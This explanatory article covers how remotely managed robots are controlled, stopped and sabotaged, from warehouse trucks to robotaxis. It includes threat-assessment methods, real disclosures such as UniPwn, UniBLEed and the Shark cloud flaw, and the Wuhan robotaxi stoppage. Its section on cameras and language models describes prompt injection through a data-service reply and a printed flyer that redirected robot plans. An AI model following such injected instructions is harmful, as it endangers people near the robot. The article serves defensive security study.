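# Remote sabotage of robots, and how the remote disabling of robots and AI systems is protected against misuse

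## How remotely managed robots are controlled and stopped

A remotely managed robot takes commands, software updates or supervision over a network. Driverless warehouse trucks, delivery robots and many drones work this way. Companies often run them as a fleet, with one management service directing many robots. The network lets an operator send a robot to a new task, or halt it, from another building or another country. Attackers can use the same connection for remote sabotage, which means taking a robot over, stopping it or cutting it off from its operators. The next section describes real takeovers.

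Many of these robots also have a built-in command for disabling them remotely, which much of the press calls a "kill switch". Owners have good reasons to want one, since a malfunctioning robot may be out of anyone's reach. But a saboteur who gains control of the command can stop a whole warehouse, so whoever secures the robot has to secure its stop function too.

### The parts of a warehouse robot

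The example here is a low, driverless truck that carries pallets between shelves and packing stations. Omron's *MD-series Platform User's Manual* describes one such commercial machine. A battery powers the drive-wheel motors. Safety laser scanners check for people and obstacles around the truck. On similar robots from ABB, the scanners change their protective zones as the speed and load change. The truck has emergency stop buttons on its body, and Omron wants every such button within 600 mm of the people who may need it.

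A main computer and a separate safety controller share control of the motors. The main computer holds the map, plans the path and handles network traffic. It runs a large amount of software, which always contains some errors. The safety controller is a simple computer or circuit that can stop the machine whatever the main computer does. In Omron's truck, the NX102 unit runs the safety functions from programs installed at the factory, which Omron warns users not to modify. Any stop device that customers add must use a dual-channel circuit, in which two separate paths carry the same stop signal so that one broken wire cannot disable the device.

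The other parts are outside the truck. A local radio link, usually Wi-Fi, connects the truck to the building's network. Operators use a console or a pendant, which is a handheld controller for driving the truck directly. The fleet management service assigns tasks and keeps trucks out of each other's way. It can run on a server in the building or in a cloud service. New software, maps and keys reach the robot through the update channel. Unlike a forged command, which may spoil one trip, a forged update can change how the robot behaves on every later trip.

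Omron tells customers to use its fleet manager wherever two or more trucks share a space. According to a safety guide for another mobile robot, hosted on ManualsLib, this is because the fleet manager passes each robot's position, size and planned path to the others. Omron adds that the fleet manager does not replace gates and barriers.

### From the operator to the motor

Many warehouse robots receive their orders through VDA 5050, a message format that lets one fleet management program direct vehicles from different makers. The German industry associations for carmakers (VDA) and machine builders (VDMA) publish it. Version 3.0 came out in March 2026, though most vehicles on factory floors still use version 2, according to the software vendor FlowFuse (2026). The steps below trace one order, based on VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026),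 and show where an intruder could interfere at each step.

1. The operator enters a task at the console. Someone with a stolen password can enter a forged task here, and every later part of the system will handle it as genuine.
2. The fleet management service picks a truck and computes a route, which it writes as a list of points and the stretches between them. Anyone who controls this service can read, change or withhold the orders of the whole fleet.
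3. The service hands the order to a broker, a relay server that forwards messages to the machines subscribed to them. A broker that accepts messages from unidentified senders will forward forged ones.
4. The order crosses the building by radio. A listener in range can record it if nobody has encrypted it. An attacker who gets between the two ends can alter it, or replay it, which means sending a recording of a genuine message again later. Jamming, the drowning of a radio link in interference, blocks it altogether.
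5. The truck's main computer checks that the order is well formed and turns it into wheel speeds. An intruder with root access, meaning full control of the operating system, can command the motors here without any order.
6. The motors turn for as long as the safety controller leaves them power. The truck then reports its position and condition back along the same path, whenever something relevant changes and at least every 30 seconds.

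The status reports a robot sends back need as much protection as the orders it receives. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) traced a comparable path for a robot that gets its plans from a large language model. They point out that an attacker who falsifies status messages can make a failed avoidance manoeuvre look like a success, so that the planning software works from false information. They also note that none of the components in their model keeps tamper-evident logs, so after an accident nobody could establish whether an operator, the planning software, a sensor or an intruder caused the movement. They analysed a model system on paper and have yet to test it on a physical robot, so their study is evidence of where interference is possible but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed.

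### Encryption, signatures and heartbeats

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. This keeps a listener from learning the truck's route, but it does not by itself establish who sent the message. The robot also needs authentication, a check that the message came from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it.

One way to authenticate a command is a digital signature. The sender computes it from the message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. The other common way is a secret key shared by the sender and the robot. The sender uses the key to compute a short code, which is attached to the message, and the robot uses the same key to check it. Shared keys need less computing power, but a thief who extracts the key from one robot can forge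 messages to every machine that uses it. Neither method on its own stops an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again, because an exact copy also passes the check.

A heartbeat is a message sent at fixed intervals to show that a link is alive. If none arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the link is considered lost.

VDA 5050 shows how these tools are used in practice and where they leave gaps. VDA puts cybersecurity outside the scope of the standard and leaves protocol security to whoever configures the broker. It does recommend securing the robot's communication, typically by using TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic, for the link between robot and broker. The format for immediate commands such as "pause" includes a running number, a timestamp and the robot's serial number, but no signature. In its instructions for replacing a robot's keys, VDA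 acknowledges that the sender of such a command "cannot be verified", and therefore asks for a secured download of the new keys. A robot using TLS can thus check that a command came through the right broker, but not whether the broker let in only authorised senders.

The heartbeat in VDA 5050 runs between the robot and the broker. If it fails, the broker publishes a notice that the robot registered when it connected, which alerts the fleet management service to the break. The robot keeps its order and drives on to the last point the service had already released to it, rather than stopping immediately.

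### Emergency stops and the three stop categories

An emergency stop halts dangerous motion at once, triggered by a button on the machine or by radio. Makers distinguish it from a protective stop, which a sensor such as a laser scanner triggers when someone comes too close. An industrial robot manual on ManualsLib describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that cannot replace safeguards. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and by then the scanner has usually stopped the robot.

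The machinery standards sort stops by what happens to the power. The international standard for this is IEC 60204-1, and the American NFPA 79 also uses stop categories, as the trade magazine Control Design notes. Universal Robots' *Glossary* gives the definitions for a robot arm:

- **Stop category 0** removes power immediately. The stop is uncontrolled: each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
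- **Stop category 1** keeps the power on while the robot brakes along its path, and removes it once the robot stands still.
- **Stop category 2** is a controlled stop after which the power stays on, while the safety system monitors that the robot holds its position.

For the warehouse truck, a category 0 stop depends least on working software because it needs only the loss of power, but it is harsh and could shift a tall load. A category 1 stop is gentler but relies on the drive electronics for the seconds that braking takes. Category 2 allows the quickest return to work. A machine without power can also be dangerous. Omron advises against switching its truck off on a ramp where avoidable, because the truck will roll downhill if someone releases the brakes to move it by hand.

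(The word "category" has a second meaning in this field, and Universal Robots warns against confusing the two. A "Category 3" safety circuit is one in which no single fault can cause the loss of the safety function. It has nothing to do with stop categories.)

The remote commands in VDA 5050 are not emergency stops, and VDA states that the document is not a safety standard. Every compliant robot must support a pause command, which ends automatic driving without waiting for the next point on the route, and a cancel command, which may not take effect until the robot reaches that point. VDA 5050 also has a shutdown command, which works only on an idle robot. After shutting down, the robot is off the network, so nobody can restart it through VDA 5050.

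All of these commands are sent on a "best effort" basis, meaning that the messaging protocol sends each one once and does not confirm delivery. If the truck does not report a pause, the operator's software can detect this and send the command again. Resending is harmless because a second pause changes nothing, but it takes time and a working link. A safety-rated stop button has to meet a very different standard.

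Restarting a robot safely matters as much as stopping it. A robot that uses VDA 5050 reports whether someone must acknowledge an active emergency stop at the machine or can do so remotely. Remote acknowledgement applies to a stop for the whole facility. The command that lifts a pause can also restart a truck that a person paused with a button on its body, if the owner has configured it to. A worker who pressed that button and is standing in front of the truck would then depend on whoever can send the remote command to act honestly.

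### Safety and security

To engineers, safety means protection from accidents, such as those caused by worn brakes, broken wires or a person stepping out from behind a shelf, while security means protection from people who intend harm. The two require different reasoning. A safety engineer can estimate how often a wire breaks and add a second one as a backup, but an attacker looks for cases the engineer left out and can make both wires fail at once.

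A robot can have either safety or security without the other. A truck with excellent scanners and brakes may never hit anyone, yet a stranger on the network may be able to stop it every ten minutes. Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety* lists this among the threats to cobots, robots that work alongside people. An attacker can put a cobot out of service by triggering its emergency stop or other safety features, which work as designed during the attack. Conversely, a truck may reject every forged command and still run over a worker because its owner saved money on scanners.

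Poor security can also defeat a robot's safety measures. Karachristou and Clark list attacks that suppress alarms or falsify the robot's reported state, which could injure an operator who relies on it. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where they affect the robot's safety. The standard might therefore not cover sabotage that causes no physical harm to people, such as halting a fleet for a day. Nagaraja and colleagues treat safe physical behaviour as a security objective in its own right, alongside the usual ones of secrecy, integrity and availability.

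### The two errors of a remote stop

A remote stop can fail when someone needs it, leaving a dangerous machine running. It can also work when it should not and halt a healthy machine, which is costly in a warehouse and can be dangerous elsewhere. Measures against one error often make the other more common, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

Timeouts are the simplest case. Suppose the truck drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes when it has received no heartbeat for the length of the timeout. With a timeout of 0.2 seconds, it travels 30 centimetres before it starts to brake, but every brief Wi-Fi dropout stops it. With a timeout of five seconds, it keeps driving through brief dropouts but travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Authentication involves the same trade-off, because a strict check blocks forged stop commands but also rejects a genuine one from an operator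 whose certificate expired the night before. Karachristou and Clark therefore require that security measures not compromise the robot's speed, reliability and reaction times.

To estimate how much extra equipment can help, let *p* be the chance that a stop channel fails to pass on a genuine stop, and *q* the chance that it produces an unwanted stop in a given shift. Assume that both are 1 in 1,000 and that the channels fail independently.

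| Arrangement | Missed stop | Unwanted stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | *p*: 1 in 1,000 | *q*: 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, either one stops the truck | *p*²: 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2*q*: 2 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 2*p*: 2 in 1,000 | *q*²: 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three channels, any two stop the truck | about 3*p*²: 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3*q*²: 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two channels, the designer can only choose which error to make rare. A third channel reduces both, so spending more can partly avoid the trade-off. But the figures hold only if the channels fail independently. If all three use the same radio band, one jammer blocks them all, and if they accept the same key, an attacker who steals it can forge signals on all three.

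An attacker can also choose which error to cause. If a truck runs until it receives an order to stop, jamming can make it miss the stop, while a truck that runs only while it holds a fresh permission will stop when it shouldn't. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the worst case of a missed stop, in which a robot with no fail-safe may keep executing its last action indefinitely after it loses the link.

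## Finding the ways a robot can be taken over from a distance

A threat assessment is a systematic search for the ways someone could interfere with a machine. The assessor lists every link through which data enters or leaves the robot, then works out who could reach each link and what they could do there. Finally, the assessor ranks the threats by how much harm they would do and how many robots they would affect, since owners can rarely fix everything at once.

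### Mapping the links

Nagaraja and colleagues show how to do this in their study of robots that take their plans from a language model, and most of their method also suits simpler robots. They began with a data-flow diagram, which shows every program, data store and outside party as a shape and every movement of data as an arrow. They then drew two trust boundaries on it, which are lines around the parts that the owner directly protects. One encloses the local server that prepares the robot's orders, and the other encloses the robot.

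Arrows that cross a boundary need the closest look, because the data may come from someone dishonest. The model has six such crossings:

- the operator's interface
- the connection to the language model in the cloud
- the feed from a camera mounted in the building
- outside services that supply data such as maps or weather
- the radio link to the robot
- the robot's contact with its surroundings through sensors and motors

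At each crossing they worked through a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For the radio link, these threats include a false access point that poses as the server, as well as the eavesdropping, alteration, replay and jamming already described. The assessor must also decide which attackers to consider. Nagaraja and colleagues include a user who unknowingly passes on a harmful instruction.

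Checking one crossing at a time can miss attacks that combine several weak points, so they also traced three attacks from start to finish. In one, an outside data service adds a false instruction to its reply, saying that the site has suspended obstacle avoidance. The language model reads this while writing a plan, and the robot carries out the plan. The owner's server has no record that the model consulted the service. In the shortest attack, a user types a malicious instruction. No component between the user and the motors independently checks whether the resulting plan is safe. Adding such a check should help against all three attacks.

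The study covers a single robot, leaves out attackers who already have privileged access, and does not rank the threats it lists. A fleet owner therefore has to add how many robots each link leads to. For the warehouse truck described earlier, the list might start like this:

| Link | Who could reach it | What they could do | Robots affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth or Wi-Fi set-up on the truck | Anyone in radio range, such as a visitor | Gain root access if the truck accepts set-up from strangers | One at a time |
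| Services open on the building's network | Anyone who controls a computer on that network | Take over the main computer | Every truck with the same open service |
| Fleet management service and broker | Anyone with a stolen password or key | Forge, change or withhold orders | The whole site |
| Maker's cloud and update channel | An intruder at the maker, or any customer if permissions are too broad | Command trucks or install altered software | Possibly every customer's fleet |
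| Cameras | Anyone who can hold up a sign | Mislead trucks that interpret images with an AI model | Trucks that pass the sign |

Researchers have demonstrated weaknesses of all these kinds in real robots, though seldom in warehouse trucks.

### Wireless set-up

A new robot needs the local Wi-Fi name and password to join the network. Many makers let the owner's phone send these over Bluetooth, while others have the robot open a small Wi-Fi network of its own to receive them. This set-up channel is hard to protect because it has to work before the robot has been linked to an owner.

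The simplest mistake is to protect a robot with a widely known password. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269*, a vulnerability record from 2020, describes this mistake in two industrial transport robots, the MiR100 and MiR200. Each created its own Wi-Fi network with a well-known default password, which the maker had also printed in past user guides.

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a more serious case on 20 September 2025 under the name UniPwn. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots encrypted their Bluetooth set-up messages, but the keys were written into the software, and Makris had published them in July. The robots checked only for a fixed word to recognise an authorised user, so anyone within Bluetooth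 range could pass as one.

A second fault turned this into full control. The robot did not check the Wi-Fi details it received, so an attacker could hide commands in them that the robot then ran with root access. This is called command injection. Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only restarts the robot, but Makris said an attacker could also install a hidden program that steals data and blocks later updates.

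The two researchers had first written to Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security firm Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to switch off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

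A year later, on 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, on the Unitree G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the robot accepted a first message from any nearby Bluetooth device but required a secret key for the later steps. Each robot had its own key, which is a better design than one key for all, but Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a Unitree account without checking whether they owned the robot. Using the key and a memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up software, Laflamme gained root access to the computer that controls the motors, camera and speaker. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

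Unitree handled this report much better. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which blocks the attack as he demonstrated it. An attacker must now already have the key or use an account linked to the target robot. The faults in the robot's own software took longer to fix, and Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes them as harder to fix than the cloud service. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that should block the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it.

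Both disclosures included a warning that the attack could spread like a worm, with each infected robot taking over others in Bluetooth range. For UniBLEed, Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, which proves that spread is possible but gives little evidence of how far an infection would get. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* considers a real outbreak unlikely, because it would depend on how close together the robots are, how much their firmware varies and how quickly owners install patches. A warehouse or research lab with twenty identical robots would be far more exposed than a city where the robots are rarely in range of each other.

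### Permissions in the cloud

An attacker who goes through the maker's cloud does not need to be near the robot. Shark robot vacuums, made by the American company SharkNinja, connect to a cloud service hosted by Amazon and identify themselves with a digital certificate stored in the robot. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 took one apart and extracted its certificate. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), the certificate let its holder send and read messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon region (a geographical cluster of data centres). Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* adds that those messages could run commands with root access on other people's vacuums and expose camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

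The cloud service correctly recognised the certificate as genuine but failed to limit what its holder could do, a control called authorisation. Stronger encryption would not have fixed this. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State calls the flaw a classic case of authentication without proper authorisation.

The researcher tested remote control only on two vacuums that he had bought. He then watched one Amazon region for 24 hours and counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers. Devices with about 674,000 of those serial numbers answered a harmless probe. These figures suggest how many vacuums may have been within reach, but nobody has shown that an attacker controlled any of them.

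He had reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, after he made it public. The fault was in the cloud, so the company could protect every vacuum at once without owners installing anything. Centralised control made the flaw much larger, but also much easier to repair than the faults in Unitree's firmware.

### Open services on the factory network

Industrial robots usually sit behind a company firewall, which blocks connections from the internet but not from an infected office computer on the same network.

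CVE-2026-8153 is a flaw of this kind in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' arms. (CVE numbers are the standard labels for publicly known vulnerabilities.) TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* explains that PolyScope's Dashboard Server, which accepts commands from other machines over the network, passed them to the operating system without filtering them. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore run commands with full privileges and without a login. This is command injection, as in UniPwn, but over a cable or Wi-Fi instead of Bluetooth.

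An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the owner has switched on the Dashboard Server and its network port is reachable. Vera Mens of Claroty, an industrial security firm, found the flaw. Universal Robots fixed it in version 5.25.1, but each owner has to install the update, and a factory may be slow to do so if it means stopping production. Owners who cannot update yet can switch the service off where they don't use it, or divide the network so that office computers cannot reach the robots.

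TechRadar reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, although the article's headline claims that malware is targeting these robots.

Other robots have had similar security gaps. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (February 2026) described how he and a fellow researcher took over a Unitree Go2 by sending it network messages that it accepted without authentication. The Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog, let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi open its control page without a login.

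### Cameras and language models

Robots that use an AI model to interpret what they see can also receive instructions through their cameras. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, the security firm VicOne demonstrated this with a robot dog that had learned to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and take up a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a researcher placed a flyer with words about combat readiness in large bold type in front of the woman's picture, and the dog raised its fists.

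Nagaraja and colleagues describe the same route in one of their three attacks. An attacker who fools an ordinary vision system can make it mistake a person for a shelf, but when a language model reads a description of what the camera sees, the attacker can potentially rewrite the robot's whole plan.

VicOne, which sells robot security, staged the demonstration itself, using a robot trained to react to pictures. The demonstration is good evidence that such a model can mistake text in a scene for an instruction. It is weak evidence about warehouse trucks, many of which navigate by laser scanner and never interpret text. The assessor can skip this row for trucks of that kind.

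### Why one flaw can reach a whole fleet

How much harm a remote attack can do depends mostly on what the robots share, such as a key. Suppose a company runs 500 robots, and a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of extracting each robot's key. If every robot has its own key, the company should expect to lose control of one robot every two years. If they all use the same key, a single theft exposes the whole fleet. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, so the expected number of exposed robots rises from 0.5 to about 197 a year.

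The risk is greater if the maker puts the same key into every machine it sells. An attacker can then buy one and take it apart at home to get the key, so guarding the company's warehouse does not prevent the attack.

*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security firm IOActive, describes security flaws in the Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower. Every mower contained the same password for the maker's message broker, and the broker still had its default administrator login. Starting from one mower, the testers found 267 connected machines and confirmed that they could command any of them.

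Shared software has a similar effect, though an attacker still has to reach each robot separately. According to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2025), all Unitree models run firmware derived from the same code, which is why UniPwn worked on two robot dogs and two humanoids. A shared cloud service removes the need to reach each robot separately, because it is already connected to all of them. The supplier's staff may have the same access, which is one reason to limit what suppliers can do.

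The obvious remedy is to give each robot its own key and set permissions so that the key works only on that robot. UniBLEed and the Shark flaw show that makers have to get both right. Unitree gave each robot its own key but let strangers fetch it, and a Shark vacuum's certificate also gave access to other vacuums.

### Ranking by harm and reach

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of a flaw's severity, runs from 0 to 10. The Universal Robots flaw scores 9.8. UniPwn scores 7.3 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and UniBLEed scores 7.7 in VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. The last two scores come from different versions of CVSS, so the small gap between them means little.

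These base scores don't account for whether a person is standing next to the machine. An owner who ranked by them alone would always fix the robot arm first, which is often right because an attacker can reach it from any computer on the network. In 2018, IOActive helped develop an alternative, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds the robot's surroundings, the effect on people's safety and the consequences for other physical systems. Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, also lets owners adjust a score for danger to people, but each owner has to do this for their own site.

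Alongside the scores, CISA uses a shorter test that covers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control it gives. For UniPwn, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) shows that CISA found a published demonstration but no known exploitation, and judged that the attack can't be automated and gives total control. The judgment that it can't be automated seems to contradict the researchers' claim that the attack could spread by itself. The entry gives no reason, but the most likely explanation is that the attacker has to be within Bluetooth range.

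For the warehouse truck, a sensible ranking would put the maker's cloud and update channel first, because an attack there could alter every truck and persist after the intruder has gone. The fleet management service comes next, then open services on the trucks. Bluetooth set-up comes last if visitors rarely enter the building. Bluetooth set-up would rank higher in a hospital, where strangers walk past delivery robots all day.

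### How common these weaknesses are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first results, which cover data up to 16 November:

- Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
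- Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect people's physical safety.

The figures for robots alone are more useful than the 79.1%, which also covers software that never moves a motor. The low share of fixes is the most worrying result, though makers may have fixed some of the other half without announcing it. The safety figure is the group's own judgement, as it acknowledges, and is not based on observed accidents.

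The group also has a connection to the security industry through VicOne, a security firm that helped build the database. VicOne's researchers organise the Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests. Because VicOne sells protection, it has an interest in numbers that show a need for it, though that does not make the numbers wrong.

IOActive's research on robot security covers the longest period. In 2017 its researchers examined more than a dozen robots, including industrial arms and small humanoids, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, including services without authentication, unencrypted communication and updates without a digital signature. In 2026 the firm took part with Alias Robotics in a study of three consumer products: the lawnmower mentioned above, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The study found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them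 critical, and the same basic kinds of mistake as in 2017. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away, and anyone could replace the window-cleaning robot's firmware.

IOActive also thought that makers' reactions had not improved much. Four of the six makers it contacted in 2017 replied, and two of those promised fixes that never came. In 2026 the exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

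This comparison shows that some makers still sell robots without protections that IOActive recommended nine years earlier. It cannot show that robots in general are as insecure as they were in 2017, because it covers only three consumer gadgets, which are very different from the robots of that year. IOActive also sells security assessments, so it may benefit from reporting flaws. At least one company, Unitree, did repair its cloud service quickly.

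Looking for vulnerabilities has clearly become cheaper and faster. An AI agent did most of the analysis in the 2026 study, starting with only the product's name and access to the robot, while people guided it and stepped in when it reached the makers' cloud systems. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that, in a separate project, researchers at the security firm Forescout used AI models to search ten pieces of widely used networking software and confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new. The models cost between about $1,200 and $2,300 to run. The search took about 10 hours and checking the results took another 80, while a comparable manual analysis in 2020 and 2021 had taken roughly nine months.

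Forescout's system found only 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities in a test, and it was worse at finding design faults than memory errors. Most of the robot flaws in this section are design faults, such as a missing login or ownership check. AI tools may not stay weak at finding these, since Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic errors without any hints in a December 2026 test. Such tools also make it easier for owners to search for vulnerabilities, but an owner who finds a flaw still has to wait for a patch, and some older devices no longer have a maker to write one.

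### How often attackers use them

Nearly everything above comes from researchers who attacked robots they owned or had permission to test. The number of known flaws is also a poor guide to the number of attacks, because it depends heavily on which robots researchers study. Mayoral-Vilches says they concentrate on Unitree largely because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Another maker may have no recorded flaws because its robots are too expensive for researchers to buy.

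Some published totals combine actual attacks with vulnerabilities that researchers reported. VicOne, for example, counts more than 20 "security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. IOActive's 2018 ransomware for SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots, which disrupted the robots and disabled their factory reset, was also a demonstration.

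Some malicious takeovers have been confirmed. In May 2024 strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, as Australia's public broadcaster ABC reported that October. The victims were frightened and lost some privacy, but none were injured. A few months later, CISA recorded a weakness in Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers that let anyone work out the root password from the model and serial number. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-11147* (2025), an intruder already needed some access to the robot to use the password, and CISA knew only of a demonstration.

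The sceptics are therefore right that remote takeover of robots is so far much rarer than the number of flaws would suggest, but there are two reasons not to be too reassured. An attack can look like an ordinary malfunction, and owners have little chance of telling the two apart if their robots keep no tamper-proof logs. Attackers also tend to choose profitable targets, and until recently few companies would have lost enough money from a halted fleet to make extortion worthwhile. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots, which are familiar to anyone who already breaks into company networks.

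## Choosing what a robot does when it is stopped or loses its link

An owner who has repaired a robot's known weaknesses still has to plan for its link failing or someone cutting it. How much an attacker gains depends largely on what the robot does in the next few seconds. Engineers call the condition in which a machine does the least harm its safe state. The warehouse truck's safe state is usually standing still with the brakes on, although a stationary truck can block a fire exit. For some other machines, standing still or losing power is among the worst options.

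### When standing still is dangerous

A factory arm is the easiest case. A fence usually keeps people away from it, and its brakes engage when the power goes, so stopping it does little harm beyond lost production. But an arm that stops while it has someone pinned against a workbench will hold them there, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load when the power goes.

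A walking robot needs power to stay upright, because its motors correct its balance many times a second. A category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, makes a humanoid fall over, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect. The robot does less harm if it crouches or sits down before losing power, but this takes time and working balance software. If an intruder controls that software, the operator may have to cut the power and accept the fall. Robot dogs are easier to stop safely because they can fold their legs and lie down.

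A drone with several rotors falls if its motors stop. Instead, it can hover until the battery runs out. It can also land where it is, which is fine over a field but dangerous over a motorway, or fly back to its starting point if it can still determine its position and nothing is in the way. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it has to circle. The best choice depends on where the drone is, so the operator has to plan the response for each route before take-off.

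With a surgical robot, a surgeon at a console moves instruments inside the patient's body. If the link between console and instruments fails, the instruments should hold still, because pulling them out automatically could tear tissue. But holding still is safe only for a short time, because the patient may start to bleed or need resuscitation. A trained team must therefore be beside the patient, able to remove the instruments by hand and finish the operation.

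A driverless car can stop safely in a car park, but on an elevated road with no hard shoulder, other drivers may run into it, and its passengers cannot get out without walking through traffic. The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the term needs a minimum standard. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3 automation, which needs a person ready to take over. Driverless taxi companies say their cars are level 4, which needs no driver.

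### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic police officer said 100 or more cars had stopped.

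One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the city's Third Ring Road when his taxi stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The doors worked, but he stayed inside because of the fast traffic. Customer service did not answer, and after about half an hour the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped taxis.

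Some passengers got help much faster than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one who pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and was offered a refund. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger said the SOS system kept hanging up on him and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. When a car stops and leaves the rest to a help line, its passengers' safety depends on that help line, which gets the most calls during a mass stoppage.

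The official cause is still unknown. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, and on 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the investigation's results. By July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed any details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not explained the fault or what it had changed.

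Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once suggested they had lost communication with Baidu's servers, not that the driving software had failed. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who also suspected the cloud connection, or a flaw in the algorithms, and thought the problem had activated a "safe stop" function. A lost connection fits the recorded message about the network, but it remains an inference. If it did trigger the safe stop, the cars did what their designers intended, and the mistake was to treat a stop in a traffic lane as safe.

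FintecDaily reported that an industry insider quoted by the Chinese news site The Paper defended the stop as a deliberate safety strategy. That defence is reasonable for one car with a broken sensor on a quiet street, but much weaker for 100 cars on major roads, where they endanger other drivers and are too many for the company's staff to reach quickly. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

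Three Chinese government agencies called in officials from cities with driverless vehicles and told them to review safety, and the government stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Without new permits, companies could not add cars or expand to new cities. The review ended in late June, and the government then gradually resumed issuing permits. By early August, Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts, about four months after it had suspended the service.

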